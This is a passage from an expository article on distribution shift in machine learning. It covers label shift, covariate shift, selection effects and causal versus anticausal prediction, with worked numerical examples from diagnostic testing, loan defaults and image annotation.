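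Usher-Smith and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that many diagnoses divide a continuous quantity at a cut-off. Diabetes, for instance, means a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. Any measurement has some error, and the people it misclassifies are mostly those close to the cut-off. In a population with lower glucose overall, fewer people have diabetes, and more of those who do are only just above the cut-off. The test therefore misses a larger share of them, which lowers its sensitivity, while its specificity rises. In simulations, moving the average in this way changed sensitivity and specificity by up to 30% and likelihood ratios tenfold.

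Real tests also show the effect, though less uniformly. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

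The resulting error can be large enough to matter to a patient. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a doctor is choosing a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With those figures and the correct prevalence of 10%, Bayes' rule gives a 78% probability of infection after a positive result. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a probability of 50% at the same prevalence.

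In the diabetes simulation, the mechanism that produces a reading from a glucose level stays fixed, but P(reading | diabetes) changes because "diabetes" groups together people with very different glucose levels, and the mix within the group changes. So the independence of mechanism and input can hold for the underlying cause even when it fails for the label that doctors record. The likelihood ratios in the simulation also fall as prevalence rises, so the posterior odds rise by a smaller factor than the prior odds. An analyst who applied the odds formula with the old likelihood ratios would therefore overcorrect.

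### When the conditional survives

Under pure label shift, the conditional at an input x stays the same if and only if every label that can produce x has changed in frequency by the same factor. This follows from the ratio P′(y|x)/P(y|x) above, since P(x)/P′(x) is the same for all labels. With two labels, one becomes more common when the other becomes rarer, so their factors always differ. The conditional then stays the same for every input only if no input can come from both classes. In that case, P(Y|X) is always 0 or 1, whatever the prior, as long as both classes still occur. With more than two labels, the conditional can also stay the same at inputs that more than one label can produce. For example, if some scrawls could be either a 4 or a 9, and 4s and 9s both become twice as common, P(Y|X) for those scrawls doesn't change.

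An example from González and colleagues illustrates this condition. They train a recogniser on the digits 0 to 9 and use it on binary numbers, which contain only 0s and 1s. They first state that P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets, but later correct this. It is the same for legible digits, but a smudge that could be a 0 or a 6 in the training data can only be a 0 in the binary data.

Classes that do not overlap in the complete input may still overlap in a summary of it. For example, every photograph in a set might clearly show either a cat or a dog, while an imperfect classifier gives some of them a 70% chance of being cats. If cats become more common, the share of cats among those photographs rises. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, restates a general result from a 2022 paper that when P(Y|X) is fixed, the distribution of Y given a summary of X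 stays fixed for every possible target distribution only if the summary is as informative about Y as X itself. Few summaries are that informative. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends label-shift methods in many cases where the classes do not overlap in the complete input, even though the covariate-shift assumption also holds, because a few class proportions are easier to work with than a distribution over images.

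The other exception is a pair of changes that cancel. If P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, P(Y|X) stays fixed exactly when

P′(x|y) / P(x|y) = [P′(x) / P(x)] × [P(y) / P′(y)]

for every input and label that occur together. In the disease example, suppose that prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. For a positive test still to mean a 50% chance of illness and a negative test a 1.2% chance, sensitivity would have to rise from 90% to 98.3% and the false positive rate from 10% to 42.1%. A cheaper test kit would hit those two numbers only by accident. A clinic that chose whom to admit by their test results would hit them automatically, since selection on X keeps the conditional fixed in either causal direction.

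### Correcting for label shift

If the analyst knows the new prevalence, the odds formula is the whole correction. Usually the analyst has only unlabelled inputs from the target and must estimate the prevalence from them. With two classes, the share of people a test or classifier flags as positive is

P′(flagged) = t × p′ + f × (1 − p′),

where t is the true positive rate, f is the false positive rate and p′ is the unknown prevalence. Under label shift t and f are the same as in the source, so

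p′ = [P′(flagged) − f] / (t − f).

In the disease example, this is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, which is correct. Epidemiologists were using this kind of estimate by 1966.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the formula to any number of classes. It gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. The true January rate is probably higher than 5%. If the classifier catches 60% of cases, for example, its false positive rate must be about 0.04%, and the formula gives a January rate of 8.3%.

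For several classes, the two error rates become a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for cases that belong to each class. Lipton and colleagues multiply the inverse of this matrix by the shares of each prediction in the target, and this gives the ratio P′(y)/P(y) for every class. They then use those ratios as weights to retrain the classifier. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but the method needs three conditions:

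- P(X|Y) is the same in source and target.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that t and f differ.

Invertibility ensures that only one set of class proportions could have produced the predictions. Schölkopf and colleagues state the requirement for the mechanism itself, calling P(X|Y) injective if no two distributions of the cause lead to the same distribution of the effect. When the matrix is barely invertible, small errors in the predicted proportions cause large errors in the estimated class proportions. When t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. When t is 0.55 and f is 0.45, the same error moves the estimate by 10 points.

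Marco Saerens and colleagues popularised a different method in 2002 that uses the expectation maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the steps. The algorithm takes the source prevalence as its first estimate. It then adjusts the predicted probability for each target case by the ratio of the current estimate to the source prevalence, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the disease example, the estimate starts at 10% and the first step raises it to 26%, which is the covariate-shift answer. Later steps correct it to 40%, then 46%, and it approaches 50%.

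EM averages predicted probabilities, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the source cases given a 70% chance of illness are ill. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated. The 2019 paper shows that temperature scaling, a common fix, can leave the average prediction different from the true class proportions even when there has been no shift. Some of that difference would then appear in EM's estimate as a change in prevalence.

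With good enough estimates of this kind, an anticausal predictor can track changes in P(Y|X) without any target labels. In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) find that the predictor's extra error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled target inputs. But this requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed, which González and colleagues describe as hard to achieve or verify in practice.

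The condition about classes can fail too. If the target contains a class that is missing from the source, the target's class proportions cannot be determined without further assumptions. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) describes one such assumption, that no class's input distribution is a mixture of the other classes' distributions and something else. The reverse problem occurs when the target's labelling rules omit a class that is present in the source. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports that the estimation and detection procedures in the study did not reveal this omission, so the analyst had to learn of it from the data's documentation.

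### Relaxing the fixed mechanism

Several recent methods let P(X|Y) change in a limited way. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, allow it to change by a factor that is the same for all classes:

P′(x|y) / P(x|y) = h(x) for every label y.

This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior odds and cancels, so the odds formula still holds and can be used without estimating h. Lang and Liu prove that unlabelled target inputs determine the new class proportions if every class still occurs and the classes' input distributions are linearly independent.

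In an invented example, a scan can come back positive, unclear or negative. The probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% for ill people, and 10%, 30% and 60% for healthy people. A new laboratory cuts unclear results from 30% to 16% in both groups and makes each of the other results 1.2 times as common. Sensitivity is now 72% and the false positive rate is 12%. If the true prevalence is 30%, 30% of people test positive, but the error-rate formula with its old values of 0.6 and 0.1 estimates the prevalence at 40%. EM gives the correct 30%, which agrees with the finding in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) that EM recovers the true proportions under the two-class form of this assumption.

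General conditional shift is still a restrictive assumption. For a test with only two outcomes, it allows no change in the outcome probabilities within each class, since they have to sum to one and h must then equal 1 everywhere. Lang and Liu motivate it with COVID-19, after which even patients with a known disease had different symptoms. But the assumption requires each symptom's frequency to have changed by the same factor for every disease. A new variant that causes a sore throat in COVID patients but changes nothing for people with hay fever would violate it.

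*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) assumes that, given the label and some of the inputs, Z, the other inputs have a fixed distribution. If Z includes age, the prevalence of a disease can rise among the old and fall among the young. Sparse joint shift, from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), lets the joint distribution of the label and a few inputs change, while the distribution of the remaining inputs given those stays fixed. Either approach could handle part of the spectrum effect. In the exercise test for coronary disease, an analyst could include blood pressure in Z and would then not have to assume that the test is equally sensitive for all patients.

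Factorizable joint shift is a broader assumption, requiring only that P′(x,y)/P(x,y) be a function of x times a function of y. It includes label shift, where the function of x is constant, and covariate shift, where the function of y is constant. Tasche (2026) shows in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that every shift of this kind amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, as when a disease spreads and a clinic then admits patients by their test results. But under this broader assumption, unlabelled inputs no longer determine the prevalence in the target. When half of the people in the target test positive, the prevalence is 50% under label shift and 26% under covariate shift. Factorizable joint shift allows any prevalence between 0 and 100%, so the analyst has to know something about how the cases arose and how they got into the data.

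## Which causal structures and sampling rules keep the conditional fixed

P(Y|X) is the same in the source and target populations if X blocks every path between Y and the domain variable D. Whether X does so depends on where the arrows from D go, as well as on the arrow between X and Y. Knowing only whether X causes Y or Y causes X is therefore not enough to tell whether P(Y|X) will carry over to a new population. The textbook rule from *Dive into Deep Learning*, which pairs causal prediction with covariate shift, does not account for D.

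Two data sets can also differ because of how their units were selected. A selection variable, S, is 1 for units that enter the data and 0 for units that do not. Arrows lead into S from whatever the selection depended on, whereas arrows lead out of D into whatever differs between the populations. As with D, if X blocks every path between Y and S, the selected data have the same distribution of Y given X as the population they came from.

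In the table, U is an unrecorded variable, and Xc and Xe are recorded causes and effects of the label.

| Graph | Conditional | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D → X → Y | Fixed | One region has more smokers, and smoking causes lung cancer |
| X → Y ← D | Changes | Two states set different income limits for the same benefit |
| D → Y → X | Changes | A disease that causes positive tests becomes more common |
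| Y → X ← D | Changes | A new test kit gives more false positives |
| X → S, with X → Y or Y → X | Fixed | A clinic admits patients by their test results |
| Y → S | Changes | A bank keeps all its records of defaults and few of its other records |
| X → S ← Y | Changes | A hospital admits people who have either of two diseases |
| D → U → Y ← X | Changes | More homes have hard water, which damages boilers and which nobody recorded |
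| X ← U → Y, with D → U or D → X | Changes | Severity affects both treatment and recovery, and doctors at another hospital prescribe differently |
| Xc → Y → Xe, with D → Xc | Fixed | Smoking becomes more common; the inputs are smoking and cough |
| Xc → Y → Xe, with D → Xe | Changes | Healthy people start to cough more; the inputs are smoking and cough |

In the rows marked "changes", at least one path stays open, so the conditional normally differs. It can still remain fixed in special cases, for example when two changes cancel.

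### Where the populations differ

Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first row with a forecast of lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but it should not change the forecast for a person with given habits, because other people's habits should not affect that person's risk.

Storkey sets passive smoking aside in a footnote. But a smoking ban also reduces the smoke people breathe in bars and workplaces, which lowers the risk for someone whose own habits have not changed. This effect adds a direct arrow from D to Y and moves the example to the second row, where the conditional changes even though X causes Y.

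When Y causes X, an arrow from D into either variable is enough to change the conditional. An arrow into Y makes Y depend directly on D, while an arrow into X makes X a collider, so Y and D become dependent once we condition on X. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) infer in *Semi-Generative Modelling* that anyone who assumes covariate shift and thinks something external changed the inputs is implicitly treating the inputs as causes of the label.

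Sometimes the input is a measurement of the label's cause, rather than a cause or effect of the label itself. Storkey calls a change in such a measurement "domain shift" and gives inflation as an example. Suppose a borrower's chance of default depends on what their income can buy, while the lender records the income in current money. If prices and wages both double, a recorded income of $40,000 buys what $20,000 used to, and the chance of default at $40,000 rises to what it was at $20,000. The graph is X ← purchasing power → Y, with an arrow from D into X, so X is again a collider.

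The remedy is to convert the measurements to a common scale. Sometimes the analyst can estimate the conversion from the inputs alone. For example, if two cameras photograph similar scenes, the analyst can adjust the brightness of one picture until its distribution matches the other's. This relies on the scenes being similar. If fever is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, matching the two distributions of thermometer readings would erase a real difference between the patients.

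### Who gets into the data

Bayes' rule gives the conditional among the selected units:

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y|x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

If selection depends only on x, the two selection probabilities are equal and the conditional is unchanged. This argument doesn't depend on causal direction, so it also holds for anticausal prediction.

A clinic uses the test from the earlier worked example in a population where 10% of people have the disease. It admits everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative. From every 1,000 people, it admits 90 ill and 90 healthy people with positive tests, and 1 ill and 81 healthy people with negative tests. Half of the admitted positives are ill, and so are 1.2% of the admitted negatives, the same as in the general population. But among the clinic's patients, the prevalence is 35%, the test's sensitivity is 99% instead of 90%,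 and its false positive rate is 53% instead of 10%.

In this clinic, the uncorrected 50% probability of illness after a positive test is right. An analyst who assumed label shift because the disease causes the test result would wrongly correct it. Since 69% of the patients test positive, the label-shift formula would put the prevalence at 73% and raise the probability of illness after a positive test to 96%.

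Storkey gives another example of selection, in which someone cleaning a set of handwritten characters throws out the illegible ones. This may remove more 4s than 1s, if people write 4s less clearly. But if the cleaner looks only at the image, selection depends on X alone, and P(digit | image) is unchanged for the images that remain. Some overlap is still lost, because the source no longer contains illegible characters and so has no data on which digits they usually are. If the cleaner knows the intended digit and discards images that do not look like it, selection depends on both variables and the conditional changes as well.

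Selection that depends on the label changes the conditional in both causal directions. Suppose a bank predicts default from income and has records of 100,000 loans, of which 2,000 ended in default. To save computation, its analysts keep all 2,000 defaults and a random 2,000 of the other 98,000 loans. A default is 49 times as likely as any other loan to be kept, which multiplies the odds of default at every income by 49. A borrower with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of 33%, although income is a cause of default and nothing about borrowers has changed. P(X|Y) stays fixed, so sampling can produce label shift even in causal prediction.

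The bank chose its sampling rate, so it can correct for it by dividing the odds by 49. Storkey notes that practitioners often skip this correction, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to perform better. Skipping it amounts to assuming that a missed default costs exactly 49 times as much as a refused good loan. A bank may care much more about missed defaults, but the sampling rate had nothing to do with those costs.

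Selection on the label can also be accidental. Storkey remarks that sensors are more likely to fail in the conditions that produce extreme measurements. If floods carry away river gauges, the data will lack the highest levels, and a model that predicts river level from rainfall will underestimate the level after heavy rain.

Selecting cases by a common effect of X and Y can make X and Y related in the sample even if they are unrelated in the population. For example, among cars that will not start, those without a flat battery are more likely to have an empty tank. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It also arises in a hospital that admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated diseases, because patients who lack one disease must have the other.

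Selection can bias the conditional without depending on the label directly. It is enough that an unrecorded variable influences both. For example, employers pay wages only to people who work, and ambition may affect both a person's wage and whether they work. In a standard model, which Storkey describes, the label is Y = f(X) + ε, and a unit enters the data if another noise term, ν, exceeds a threshold g(X). If the two noise terms don't depend on X, the average label among the selected units is

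E(Y | x, S = 1) = f(x) + E(ε | ν > g(x)).

If ε and ν are independent, the last term is zero and selection causes no bias. Suppose instead that both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and ε has a standard deviation of $5 an hour. Where half of the people with a given education work, the average wage in the data is about $2 an hour higher than the average that all people with that education could earn. Where only 16% work, it is about $3.80 higher. James Heckman proposed the first correction for this problem in 1974, assuming that f and g are linear and the noise is normal.

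Even selection on the label does not harm transfer between two populations when the selection rule is the same in both. The conditional after selection depends only on P(Y|X) and the selection rule, not on P(X). If two hospitals serve areas with the same P(Y|X) and admit patients by the same rule, their patients have the same conditional, even if one area's population is much older. A predictor trained at one hospital will still be wrong for people whom neither hospital admitted.

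### Unrecorded causes

When something influences the label and is missing from the inputs, the conditional is an average over its possible values:

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

The first factor can be the same everywhere and P(y|x) will still change if P(u|x) does.

As an invented example, let Y = 1 if a boiler breaks down within five years, x = 1 if the boiler is old, and u = 1 if the home has hard water. The chance of a breakdown is

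P(Y = 1 | x, u) = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.4u.

Old boilers are equally common in homes with hard and soft water, so u is independent of x, but nobody recorded which homes have hard water. The share of homes with hard water is 20% in the source town and 70% in the target town.

| | Source town | Target town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breakdown, new boiler | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 38% |
| Chance of breakdown, old boiler | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 48% | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 68% |

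Age causes breakdowns here, and there is no hidden common cause, since hard water doesn't influence the boiler's age. The conditional still rises by 20 percentage points. If the analyst records u, the conditional given both x and u is the same in the two towns, because conditioning on u blocks the chain D → u → Y.

One part of the conditional is the same in both towns: an old boiler is 30 percentage points more likely to break down than a new one. If half of the boilers in the target town are old and 53% of all boilers there break down, then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4q = 0.53, so the share of homes with hard water, q, is 0.7, and both of the new conditional probabilities follow. The analyst needs the total number of breakdowns but no record of which boilers broke down. This works only because hard water adds the same 40 points for new boilers as for old ones.

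A stand-in for the missing cause restores only part of the stability. Suppose the data record whether the owner has noticed limescale, as 90% of owners with hard water have and 10% of owners with soft water have. Among new boilers in homes with limescale, the chance of a breakdown is 38% in the source town and 48% in the target town. In homes without limescale, it is 11% and 18%. Recording limescale cuts the error from 20 points to about 10 in homes with limescale and 7 in homes without it. Some error remains because a home with limescale is more likely to have hard water in a town where hard water is common.

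If X and the label have a hidden common cause, the conditional can change even when the only arrow from D goes into X. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals are severely ill. Without a certain drug, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover. With the drug, 90% and 50% do. At the source hospital, doctors give the drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and the records do not mention severity. There, 54% of patients who get the drug recover, compared with 75% of those who don't. At the target hospital, doctors give the drug to 80% of each group, and the recovery rates are 70% with the drug and 55% without it. A predictor trained at the source hospital would therefore predict a lower recovery rate for target patients who get the drug, when their rate is actually higher. The illness and the drug's effects are the same at both hospitals, but conditioning on the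 drug opens the path D → drug ← severity → recovery, so recovery given the drug depends on the hospital.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers the case in which the distribution of the hidden common cause, U, changes. P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can then all change at once, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the change. P(X,Y|U) stays fixed, but an analyst who has no record of U cannot use this.

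Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data from several populations. Y rises with X within each population, but a linear model fitted to X in the pooled data has a negative slope. Adding summaries of each population's inputs, such as their mean and spread, is enough to recover the right direction, because a population's average X carries information about its average U. Adding a recorded variable that is informative about U improves predictions for new populations further. Reddy and colleagues believe that hidden variables usually influence both X and Y in practice, and they support this with estimates from benchmark data.

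Storkey describes a similar category, "source component shift", and suggests that it may be the most common kind of shift. For example, a retailer may buy products from several factories, in shares that vary with the supply chain. If the factories differ in both the recorded features of their products and the defect rate, a change in shares will normally change P(defect | features). But P(defect | features) stays fixed if the features identify the factory, as when each factory uses its own casing. The probability of factory u given features x, P(u|x), is then 0 or 1 whatever the shares.

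### Inputs that include both causes and effects

Real sets of inputs often mix causes of the label with its effects. A doctor predicting a disease may know the patient's risk factors, Xc, and also their symptoms, Xe. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the conditional given both stays fixed if the only arrow from D goes into Xc. In the graph Xc → Y → Xe,

P(y | xc, xe, D) = P(y|xc) P(xe|y) / Σ P(y′|xc) P(xe|y′),

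where the sum runs over all labels y′. The distribution of the risk factors has cancelled out, and both remaining mechanisms are the same in every population, so nothing on the right depends on D.

Suppose that a disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and that 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a cough. Among people with a cough, a smoker has a 50% chance of being ill and a non-smoker has a 17% chance, however many people smoke. If a predictor used only the cough, the probability of illness would depend on the smoking rate. If 20% of people smoke, 26% of those who cough are ill, and if 50% smoke, 36% are. Adding the cause (smoking) to the inputs therefore makes the effect (the cough) safe to use, because it blocks the path from D to the disease.

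The label-given-input distribution no longer stays fixed if D also has an arrow into the symptoms. For example, if a cold is going round the target population and 40% of healthy people cough, a smoker with a cough has only a 33% chance of being ill. An arrow from smoking to coughing does not cause this problem, although von Kügelgen and colleagues leave it out of their model. With that arrow, the formula uses P(xe | xc, y) instead of P(xe | y), and P(xe | xc, y) is still the same in every population.

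D may also have an arrow into the disease itself. *A generalized approach to label shift* covers this case with a theorem for inputs x and z, which could be symptoms and age. If P(x|y,z) is fixed, then

P′(y|x,z) is proportional to P(y|x,z) × P′(y|z) / P(y|z).

If a population has more old people but the same risk at each age, the distribution of the label given age stays the same. If the risk has changed at some ages, the prediction needs a correction that depends on age.

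In an example from the same paper, the risk of a disease rises from 40% to 50% among people over 40 and falls from 20% to 10% among younger people. The two age groups are the same size, so the overall prevalence remains 30%, and an analyst who checked only the prevalence would miss the change. The odds of disease should go up by a factor of 1.5 for the older group and down by a factor of 2.25 for the younger. If one patient from each group previously had a 50% risk given their age and symptoms, the older patient now has a 60% risk and the younger one 31%.

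### Selection diagrams and transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, use graphs of this kind, which they call selection diagrams, to study when the results of an experiment apply to other populations. Their S variables mark differences between populations, as D does here. They note that when S instead stands for the selection of units into a study, the arrows point towards it.

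A selection diagram has an arrow from a marker into every variable whose function or noise distribution might differ between the populations. Where an arrow is missing, the analyst assumes that the variable's function and noise distribution are the same across populations. An analyst who draws an arrow into every variable makes no such assumption, and so has no basis for transferring results from one population to another.

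A causal effect is transportable if the analyst can work it out for the target from experiments in the source and passive observation of both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age, z, is the same in both cities, then

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z),

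where the sum runs over ages. With invented numbers, suppose that a treatment cures 20% of people under 40 and 60% of older people. If half of Los Angeles is over 40, it would cure 40% of people there, and if three quarters of New York is over 40, it would cure 50% there.

Suppose instead that neither city recorded age, but both recorded language skills, which improve with age, and that New Yorkers have better skills. The cure rate in New York is 50% if their skills are better because they are older, but 40% if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn earlier. The recorded data could look the same in both cases. The analyst can't fix this by assuming the effect is the same in both cities at each skill level, since New Yorkers and Angelenos with equal skills may have quite different ages. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result transfers is a causal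 question, which statistics alone cannot settle.

A treatment's effect can be transportable even when the conditional changes. Differences in who receives the treatment don't change its effect, because an experiment assigns the treatment at random. At both hospitals above, giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would raise the recovery rate from 55% to 70%. But P(recovery | drug), the conditional that a predictor learns, is 54% at one hospital and 70% at the other.

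Schölkopf and colleagues object that conditional independences miss some useful kinds of stability. For example, a function can stay the same while the noise changes. A selection diagram represents this change as an arrow into the label, so the conditional fails the test. In the boiler example, the diagram correctly shows that the chance of a breakdown will change, but it doesn't show that the 30-point difference between old and new boilers will stay the same. A failed test therefore rules out using the old conditional unchanged, but the source data may still be useful.

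### When nobody knows the graph

Analysts rarely know the causal graph for certain, and drawing a selection diagram requires them to also know where the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this is demanding but argue that no one can justify transferring a finding without that knowledge. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly defend their own graph by pointing out that covariate shift can't be tested without labels from the target and already involves causal assumptions.

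Anyone who reweights source data by P′(X)/P(X) assumes that X blocks every path between D and Y, or that the effects along the open paths happen to cancel. Drawing the graph adds nothing to that assumption, but it lets a colleague look at the missing arrows and ask, for example, whether two hospitals use the same thermometers or whether their doctors prescribe in the same way.

Assuming a fixed conditional restricts the causal graph to a class but doesn't identify which graph in that class is correct. The inputs could be causes of the label whose distribution has changed, effects of the label that determined which cases entered the data, or a mixture of causes and effects in which only the causes shifted. Guessing the graph is no better than guessing that the conditional is fixed.

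The test requires only part of the graph, and none of the functions or the strengths of the arrows. If a clinic follows a written policy of admitting patients by their test results, knowing the policy is enough to conclude that the conditional stays fixed, whichever way causation runs. When the inputs differ for some other reason, the analyst must also know which inputs are causes of the label and which are effects.

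## Deciding which direction a real prediction task runs

The causal direction of a prediction task depends on how its labels were produced. The inputs and labels alone often don't show how that happened, and two data sets with the same images and nearly the same labels can have opposite causal directions.

Suppose a form shows a printed 7 above an empty box and asks people to copy it. The input is a scan of the box, and the label is the printed digit. The label led to the image, much like the writer's intention in Schölkopf and colleagues' example, so predicting the label is anticausal. Now suppose a historian collects digits from old letters and pays an annotator to type what they see. The label is now the annotator's response to the image, so predicting it is causal.

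*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests testing whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image before the label was recorded. If so, the image causes the label. Adding a stroke to a scanned digit might change the annotator's answer, but it would not change which digit the form asked for. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the order of events instead. Whichever of the input and the label came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other from it rather than producing both from a shared source.

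| Input | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a digit | The digit that the writer set out to write | Anticausal |
| Image of a digit | What an annotator reads in the image | Causal |
| Photograph of a skin lesion | Biopsy result | Anticausal |
| Photograph of a skin lesion | A dermatologist's grade from looking at it | Causal |
| Brain scan | Tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the scan | Causal |
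| English sentence | The Spanish translation that someone made from it | Causal |
| English sentence | The Spanish original that someone translated | Anticausal |

### The dispute about annotated images

Researchers disagree about whether image recognition is causal or anticausal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with an imagined conversation between two students, one of whom disagrees with a lecture by Schölkopf on digits. This student argues that most supervised learning is causal because it predicts human annotations from pixels. Data collectors often have several people label each image, so that the image all but determines the label. If annotators work the same way everywhere, P(Y|X) will be the same everywhere. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents this as the opposite of the anticausal view and also concludes that P(Y|X) should be stable when the labels are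 annotations.

Both views can be right, since they concern different labels, but the user of a predictor usually cares about only one of them. Suppose radiologists call every scan with a certain kind of shadow "suspicious". At a referral clinic 40% of these shadows are cancers, and in a screening programme 5% are. P(suspicious | scan) is the same in both places, so a predictor of the radiologists' label transfers perfectly. But P(cancer | scan), which is what the patient wants to know, differs by a factor of eight for these scans. Castro and colleagues make a related point about tumour outlines: a model learns to reproduce the way its annotators draw, not the true anatomy.

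The distribution of labels that annotators give to a particular input, P(Y|X), may not be stable either. Castro and colleagues use the term "annotation shift" for cases where the same image would get different labels in different places, for example because hospitals use different grading scales, or because trainees label the images at one hospital and senior radiologists at another. Annotators trying to recover an underlying fact also have expectations about how common it is. A radiologist who sees few cancers may call fewer borderline shadows suspicious. P(Y|X) then depends on the prevalence of the disease, even though the label is a response to the image.

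### Medical images

For skin lesions, Castro and colleagues treat the biopsy result as a close stand-in for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance. Editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result. But a dermatologist grades the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at the photograph, so editing it could change the grade.

They also warn that doctors take biopsies only from lesions that already look suspicious, so the labelled images do not represent lesions in general. Whether this changes the conditional depends on what information the doctors used. If they decided from the image alone, selection depends only on X and the conditional is unchanged. If they also considered patients' reports that a mole had grown, the biopsied lesions are probably malignant more often than unbiopsied lesions that look the same.

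Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist who outlines a tumour may know the diagnosis, which adds an arrow from the disease to the outline. They still classify the task as causal, because the outline is a consequence of the image and the diagnosis together. But the disease also affects the image, and the predictor doesn't see the diagnosis, so the disease is a hidden common cause of the image and the outline. A different mix of tumour types could therefore change P(outline | image). Labels taken from written radiology reports have the same problem. Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may have relied more on blood tests or other results than on the scan.

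### Text

Jin and colleagues classify summarising, parsing and extracting information as causal, because a person reads the text and then produces the summary or annotation. They classify identifying an author's attribute as anticausal, because the attribute affects how the author writes.

Translation can be causal or anticausal, and training data usually mix the two. A system that translates English into Spanish does causal prediction on sentence pairs originally written in English and anticausal prediction on pairs originally written in Spanish. Question answering can also go in either direction. For SQuAD, a well-known data set, people wrote questions about passages they were given, so predicting the answer from the question is anticausal. For Natural Questions, annotators found answers to existing search queries, so the same task is causal. Jin and colleagues recommend that people who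 collect such data record which text came first.

Reviews with star ratings are harder to classify. Jin and colleagues treat them as anticausal, on the view that a writer's feeling leads to the text. But a writer might list the good and bad points first and then decide on the stars. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) adds the case where an outside annotator reads the review and infers the rating the writer would have given. In a restaurant review, the meal may also have caused both the text and the stars, with neither causing the other.

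Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort existing reviews by causal direction. They relied on a psychological finding that quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end, whereas considered judgments are closer to an average. A program scored each sentence of a review from 1 to 5. If the star rating was closer to the average of all the scores, they took the text to have caused the rating. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme score and the last one, they took the rating to have caused the text. By this rule, the text caused the rating in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

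The rule assigns every review to one direction or the other, so it would produce some split even if it detected nothing. Changing one sentence's score can also reverse its result. One of Lyu and colleagues' own examples is a four-star review whose sentences score 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average is 3.9, and the average of the peak and the end is 3.1, so the rule classifies the text as coming first. But the last sentence advises readers to order extra dipping sauce because one helping won't be enough, which sounds like praise. If that sentence had scored 4.0, the two averages would have been 4.39 and 4.34, and the result would have been reversed. Lyu and colleagues accept that nobody can now ask the reviewers what they did.

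### Features that are both causes and effects

When the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, someone has to work out which are which. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that analysts often know enough to do this even when they can't draw the full causal graph.

The direction is hard to decide when the input and the label affect each other. High body weight raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, but untreated diabetes causes weight loss. Dates can help, since weight ten years before diagnosis is a possible cause of the disease and weight at diagnosis is partly an effect. If the record contains only one undated weight, the analyst has to guess the direction.

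House prices are a similar case. Jin and colleagues give predicting Boston house prices from neighbourhood characteristics as an example of causal prediction. But prices also determine who can afford to live there, so any input that describes the residents is partly an effect of the label. Two careful people could classify this task differently, and all the evidence below depends on somebody's classification.

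### Why unlabelled inputs should help only in anticausal prediction

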